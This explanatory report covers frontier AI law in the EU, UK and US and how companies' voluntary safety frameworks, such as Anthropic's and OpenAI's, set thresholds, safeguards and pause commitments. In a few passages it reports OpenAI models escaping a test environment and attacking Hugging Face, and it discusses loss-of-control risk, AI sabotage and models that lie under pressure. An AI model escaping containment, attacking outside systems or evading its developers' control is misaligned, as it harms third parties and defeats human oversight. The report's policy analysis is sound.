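# Frontier AI regulation in the UK, the EU and the US, and its relation to AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks

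## What frontier AI regulation is about

Frontier AI regulation is the part of AI law and policy that deals with the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that build them. It is much narrower than AI regulation as a whole. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has separate chapters on prohibited uses of AI, "high-risk" systems and general-purpose models. Frontier rules apply to the model and its developer regardless of how customers use the model, and most aim to prevent a small number of very bad outcomes.

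As of 4 December 2026, the EU has binding frontier AI rules in force. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes. The bills before Congress have not become law, according to a November overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The United Kingdom has a strong testing institute but no frontier AI law.

### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude fit this definition, but a program that only reads chest X-rays does not, even if it outperforms every radiologist.

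"Among the most capable" is harder to define because the most capable models change every few months. The AI Act uses a relative test. A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models on record, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers general-purpose models that have had at least a set amount of training.

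Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access. Developers of open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The distinction matters for regulation because a company that sells access can cut off a dangerous user or withdraw the model, which it can no longer do once it has published the weights.

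Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. SB 53, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to someone else. A developer could therefore use a new model on its own code and servers for months without legally deploying it. To address this gap, the California legislature wrote separate duties for internal use, including a duty to address the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight.

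### Why the law counts arithmetic

Lawmakers would presumably rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can measure them reliably in advance. The AI Act acknowledges in Recital 111 that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better only once it is on the market or customers are using it. Regulating only then would often be too late, so the Act uses the total computation that goes into training as an approximation of capability.

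The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training a language model takes an enormous number of FLOPs because the model predicts the next fragment of a text, the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and this repeats across trillions of fragments.

A study in the EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes the two usual ways to calculate total training compute. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed the chips achieved. The parameter-based method uses the number of weights in the model and the amount of training text. A common rule of thumb is about six operations per weight for each fragment of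 text, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For a model with a trillion weights trained on ten trillion fragments, this gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26.

Compute is attractive as a measure mainly because a company knows the figure early. Training takes a lot of planning, and developers allocate computing power in advance, according to the EU AI Act recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. A developer can therefore tell before training whether the law will cover the resulting model. A test of ability can't establish this because there is no model to test yet. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53 each year, it must consider whether developers can know their status before training, how complicated that status is to determine, and whether outsiders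 can verify it.

The Joint Research Centre study describes difficulties in estimating training compute for complex model designs and in verifying training runs, including runs that a developer never declared. Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks FLOP is a flawed measure. He finds it unclear how the Commission plans to audit the count, and he objects that the approach doesn't look "technology neutral", which he says has been the gold standard for European technology law until now.

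A deeper problem is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, so a fixed threshold comes to catch models that are no longer remarkable and can miss efficient ones that are. The AI Act partly anticipates this. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, crossing the threshold creates only a presumption, the Commission can designate a model on other grounds, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission is already reviewing the figure, according to its page on *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Compute seems useful as a simple way to decide whom to look at, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a given model is.

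### The harms the rules address

Nearly every text mentions biological and chemical weapons. The fear is mainly that a model could supply the expertise needed to make one, which few people have ever had. The European Commission's *Recital 110* refers to lower barriers to entry for designing, acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one, and excludes information that anybody could find in much the same form elsewhere.

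Cyberattack is the harm with the most evidence behind it. A model that can find unknown software flaws can help owners fix them or help intruders exploit them. The EU text covers offensive cyber capability in general, including help to human attackers. SB 53 is narrower. On a plain reading, its clause on cyberattacks covers only those that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so it does not cover an attack in which a criminal directs the model at every step.

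Loss of control means that a model acts in ways its developer or user did not intend and cannot easily stop. For years it was the most speculative of the three risks. The EU recital mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. SB 53 lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the possible causes of catastrophe.

California, the EU and the US federal government focus on different risks. California sets a high threshold in SB 53, which defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident and by one of the routes the act lists. The EU's term, "systemic risk", is broader and less precise. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers harm to public health,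 safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale, and the recital adds disinformation and discrimination. The US federal government has a narrower focus. Its testing body concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

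*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that risks which were hypothetical when California passed its law are now documented concerns. Its examples are models that found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and models that gained unauthorised access to external databases. Both are relevant to the risk of cyberattack, and the second arguably to loss of control. Neither is evidence about weapons, where the case for regulation still rests more on what models might enable than on what anyone has done with them.

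### Four ways to govern a risk

A government worried about a risky product can ask the maker for voluntary commitments, require it to tell the public what it is doing, require it to meet a standard, or forbid it to sell the product without permission. These options differ in who decides what is safe enough.

Companies decide for themselves whether to keep a voluntary pledge. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is one such pledge. Signatories are to keep internal monitoring teams, commission outside assessments and set up independent board committees to receive the audit reports, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Officials called the accord "morally binding", which in effect means that no court will enforce it. As of early November, the administration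 had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). A pledge is faster to adopt than a law, however, and Congress has been debating similar measures without passing them.

A duty to disclose lets a company decide how to manage risk but requires it to make its approach public. SB 53 is mainly a law of this type. It requires large developers to write and publish a document describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Analysts at the California Assembly noted that an earlier draft prescribed no particular standards and simply required developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. The enacted law requires somewhat more than an explanation. Developers still write the document themselves, but they must also comply with it and may not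 make materially false statements about it.

Ziosi and colleagues defend this as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm. They argue that the state should therefore first make companies produce evidence and then check it. An obvious objection is that both cautious and reckless companies can satisfy a disclosure law with the evidence they produce.

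A duty to meet a standard takes the decision at least partly away from the company. The US road safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. The closest equivalent for frontier models is Article 55 of the AI Act. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art", which includes deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, and must assess and mitigate the risks they find (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). Engineers broadly agree on what a crash test measures, but the science of testing frontier models is young, so how much Article 55 demands of developers depends on how good the available tests are.

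Under a licensing system, a company needs government approval before it releases a product. Some AI hardware already requires a licence. Nvidia, for example, needs US government approval before it sells certain advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Records cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) show approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips as of 11 May, though none had shipped by that month. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires similar approval for models. An EU developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the authorities within two weeks but does not have to ask their permission.

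The argument for licensing is that it can prevent harms that disclosure would only document. The arguments against it are that it causes delay and that it requires government officials who are competent to decide whether to grant a licence. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has undergone proper safety testing before they allow its deployment, which would be a step toward licensing.

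### The public bodies

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It tests leading models before and after release (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). It does this by agreement with developers and has no regulatory powers.

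AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests by voluntary agreement. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partners, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, and in November it had no permanent director. It has since become CAISSI because President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the old one for now, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

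The US Commerce Department oversees CAISI through NIST, its standards agency. The department also licenses those chip exports, but it has only voluntary arrangements for the AI models that run on the chips.

### Why 2026, and what is at issue

Frontier AI regulation became urgent in 2026 because AI developers' systems began breaking into other people's systems. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* links the episode to a rush for government oversight. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that by the autumn many industry leaders were telling governments that they could play a crucial role in supervising AI development, but that it remained unclear how much supervision the companies would accept.

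Most leading developers already had a company safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In the preamble to SB 53, California's legislators called such frameworks an industry best practice but said that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability, with monitoring and enforcement. Whether this can work, in California or elsewhere, depends on what changes when the law requires, checks or replaces a company's own safety policy.

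## How the companies' voluntary frameworks work

A company safety framework is a set of conditional promises, which Anthropic (2026) calls "if-then" commitments in the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy. For example, if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the company has to introduce stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company hoped that other companies would copy the idea and that lawmakers would later build on it. OpenAI issued its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with a broadly similar framework.

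In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks of this kind and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to enforce these promises.

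### From a danger to a decision

A company starts by choosing which dangers to track. OpenAI tracks a harm only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

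People disagree about which risks a framework should track. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, arguing that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm (Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he pointed out that the earlier framework had a top risk level for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

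Next the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it needs stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
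- People rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself.

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's table concerns cyberattacks, so a model could become extremely good at hacking without crossing one. Under OpenAI's framework, the same ability triggers safeguards.

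The threshold for automated research is the most elaborate, and it shows how hard thresholds are to define. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. In the second, AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at double the normal pace. That means double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The second case also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that further acceleration seems likely.

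In Anthropic's example, a developer in a normal year uses three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, so its effective computing power grows ninefold (3 × 3). Two such years give 81-fold growth (9 × 9), so doubling the pace means growing 81-fold in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, because twice the research effort doesn't always produce twice the progress. Anthropic rewrote this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

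The company then tests its models against the threshold, and this step has caused the most trouble. Early versions of Anthropic's policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to argue affirmatively that a model is far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such trials finish.

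Companies also make ordinary mistakes. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic prompting techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not rush.

If a model crosses a threshold, or the company can't show that it hasn't, the company applies safeguards. Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and activated the third level in May 2025. The main defence is classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also uses access controls for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft. OpenAI has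 two threshold levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

Each company's executives decide whether to go ahead with a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. The officer is Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The decision needs the approval of both only when it rests largely on the argument that rivals' models already pose the same risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or someone he designates decides,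 and the board can overrule that decision. Neither company needs the consent of a regulator or an outside evaluator.

Finally, the company revises the policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version and a list of the changes by the day the version takes effect, but it does not have to give advance notice. It has issued nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026.

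### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how the procedure works in practice. GPT-5.3-Codex, launched in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI released with a High classification in cybersecurity, which it applied as a precaution. Seven months later, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra with a Critical classification.

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI committed to halting further development at this level until it had specified matching safeguards.

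On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and on internal tests from the preceding few days that showed significant advances in the model's coding and cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra had critical capabilities before pausing internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported that month. A company that waits for proof may spend months developing a dangerous model under safeguards designed for a weaker one.

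On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full cyber capabilities. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with ordinary ChatGPT subscribers to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The top threshold did not prevent the model's release. Less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI released it, giving the public most of its abilities and limiting the rest to a few testers. This may well have been reasonable, since defenders can use the restricted abilities to find and fix flaws, and most customers don't need them. But the arrangement depends on the model refusing other users' requests for those abilities, and OpenAI itself judged whether the refusals were good enough.

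*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, had identified this weakness more than a year earlier. It welcomed the framework's clearer structure and its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards did not generally specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". It was also moderately critical of the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its models attacked Hugging Face.

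### How the companies differ

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI follow the same general procedure but set different thresholds. The table compares the two frameworks above with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. The last three date from 2025, and the companies may have revised them since.

| Company and version | Dangers with a threshold | What follows from crossing it |
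|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), sabotage by AI, automated research | The company's own plan of safeguards; a duty to delay only in certain situations involving rivals |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, models that resist control | Review of a written safety argument before release |
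| Meta, February 2025 | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | No release at High and a stop to development at Critical, until safeguards reduce the risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | The model must stay within numerical limits on chosen tests |

Meta's consequences are the strictest on paper, but its Critical level applies only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that adds to a danger other models already pose may not reach that level. xAI's numerical thresholds are the easiest for an outsider to check, but a precise threshold can still be lenient. One was met if a model lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

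Outsiders depend mostly on what the companies publish. OpenAI reports test results when it releases a model. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is detailed. According to its contents list, the section on misaligned models argues for eight separate claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and then lists ways the argument could be wrong.

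Anthropic removes sensitive passages from the public version of a report and discloses that it has done so. At least 200 employees receive the full text. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of all or part of a report, and the review may be public or private. Otherwise, Anthropic must commission a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold.

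Anthropic gave a private version of its August report to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. The public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

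Readers could not have worked this out from the public version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish acknowledged this. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the danger METR was worried about. This is a fair point, but it means that a company's reasons for withholding evidence are strongest for the most important threshold.

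Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to address California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. It described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for practices that go beyond the law.

### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. But under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if Anthropic could not install the required safeguards immediately, it was to reduce the risk to acceptable levels by other means in the meantime.

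Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, replaced the pledge with two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals. The second sets out the measures it believes the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For the threshold on novel weapons, for instance, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to share what it learns with policymakers. It recommends that the industry adopt security that could withstand well-funded and well-staffed attackers.

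Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic had other reasons too. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would convince governments and rivals to act, but the ambiguous test results made a weak case. Political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels also looked impossible for a single company to implement. It cites a RAND study of how to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers, which found the necessary level of security "currently not possible".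 Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public, non-binding goals. One goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and had only "moderate confidence" of meeting it. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reports reaching the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system's results with those of programmes the company had run between April and September. The Roadmap does seem to lead to safety work, although Anthropic chooses the goals and grades its own results.

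Mowshowitz argued against the change in April, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credited Anthropic with openly announcing that it would not keep its promises. But he argued that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them made it harder for anyone, including the governments and rival companies Anthropic hopes to coordinate with, to trust it in future. Holden Karnofsky, who had advocated for the change, maintained that making such specific commitments had been a mistake.

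In a second post, Mowshowitz called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, and it now calls for a "strong argument" from developers that a model is safe instead of prescribing a list of controls. In his view, people are left having to trust the company. He also concluded from the two lists that if the industry recommendations are what it takes to keep the world safe, a developer that does less is presumably not doing enough.

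Anthropic and its critics are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but its critics could accept this and still have a point about reliability. A promise to stop is useful to other people mainly because it holds even when the company would lose a lot by stopping. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it faced that situation. The new position is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, in which the company promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep within its thresholds.

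Anthropic can still pause and says it would strongly consider doing so. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In the essay announcing the delay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a rule against training or releasing models above certain levels of ability unless their safety and security have improved to match. The proposed rule is close to the one Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, but it would apply to all developers.

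### Clauses about competitors

Several frameworks let a company do less if its rivals do less. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), a news report, says the company may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, and links the change to commercial pressure to release models quickly. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Google DeepMind also warned in 2025 that whether it follows its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures.

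The rationale for such a clause is sensible, since withholding dangerous help protects fewer people if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model, and it still loses the company customers. But every company can reason this way. If each may weaken its safeguards towards those of the least careful developer, one reckless release could lower standards across the industry, even if no company wanted that. OpenAI's conditions, particularly the duty to announce an adjustment, would slow this decline, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them.

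Anthropic's version works differently. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* described the new policy as one under which Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The text is more complicated. Anthropic has no general duty to delay, and its rivals' position can create one in two situations:

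- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can itself argue strongly that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good.

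If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay its models.

These duties will rarely apply. Amodei observes that American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a safe lead will be hard to find. Strong evidence that every rival is behaving well may be even harder to find, because the companies keep so much secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. Neither duty to delay would bind Anthropic in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the case that worries people most.

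On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". As Zinner points out, Anthropic had said only the day before, in the safety documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count expected progress. But the duties concerning competitors, and the duty to commission an outside review when the trust has not requested one, depend on a particular model being highly capable. Anthropic could therefore announce that it had crossed its most serious threshold without making clear whether any of these duties had begun.

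Anthropic was still evaluating the implications when it filed the amendment. It was also considering a further revision of the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

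## Where the law stands in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because the pledge was voluntary. A company that offers general-purpose models in the European Union also has legal duties that it cannot change, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The UK government promised a frontier AI law in 2024 but has not introduced one. It is now trying to address some of the risk through a bill on the cybersecurity of essential services, which was still going through Parliament on 4 December.

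### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft classified AI by its use. A program that screens job applicants was high-risk because of what employers do with it, and a company that only built a general-purpose model had no duties of its own. This approach made little sense once a single model could screen applicants, write software and answer questions about chemistry.

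The member states' governments first tried to cover such systems in December 2022, but left the details for the Commission to settle later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed separate duties for what it called foundation models. That November, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy objected, wanting developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany worried that binding rules would hold back their promising domestic developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

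The negotiators agreed on two tiers of duties in December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute, must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model. These duties are law, but a code fills in much of the detail, so France, Germany and Italy got part of what they wanted.

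The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out what providers must achieve but leaves most of the method open. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, supplies the method. Independent experts wrote it at the AI Office's invitation, with comments from about a thousand participants, and finished ten weeks after the Act's deadline. It has one chapter on transparency, one on copyright, and one on safety and security, which is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. Under that last chapter, these providers can use something close to a company safety framework to comply with the law.

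Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that follows it can use that as evidence that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't has to find other evidence. But the lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, a company that refuses to sign still has to do roughly what the Code describes.

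OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code, according to the list the Commission published in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, complaining that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act requires. The big Chinese developers were not on the list either. The Act still binds companies that did not sign, including Meta and DeepSeek, whenever they place a model on the EU market.

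xAI's choice is a little surprising. The safety chapter is the most demanding of the three for a frontier developer, and it was the one that xAI accepted. By then xAI had already promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, so the chapter asked for work it had at least said it would do. The copyright chapter touched on how it obtained its training data.

### Why the Omnibus left these duties alone

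In July 2025, before the duties began, more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models by two years. The Commission refused at first, but in November 2025 it proposed a package of amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the high-risk rules.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. It moved the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. It delayed the high-risk duties mainly because companies were supposed to meet them by following technical standards that the European standards bodies had not finished writing. Providers of general-purpose models already had the Code, and their duties had applied for almost a year. Delaying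 those duties would also have helped only a few companies, most of them American and most already signatories to the Code.

The Commission's proposal enlarged the AI Office's role. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq, the office now also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for other AI systems.

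### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office used its enforcement powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's briefing gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU and 29 August was a Saturday.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first asked about safety and security, independent outside evaluations, and how providers monitor their models once on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

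The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. The office asked them for the missing summaries and for an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright law. A year after the duty to publish began, a fair number of companies were apparently ignoring it, although some may have had only older models, for which the deadline had not yet passed.

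The letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some kinds of AI system, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but according to Mondaq, a provider of a general-purpose model risks a fine if it ignores one or gives a misleading answer. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

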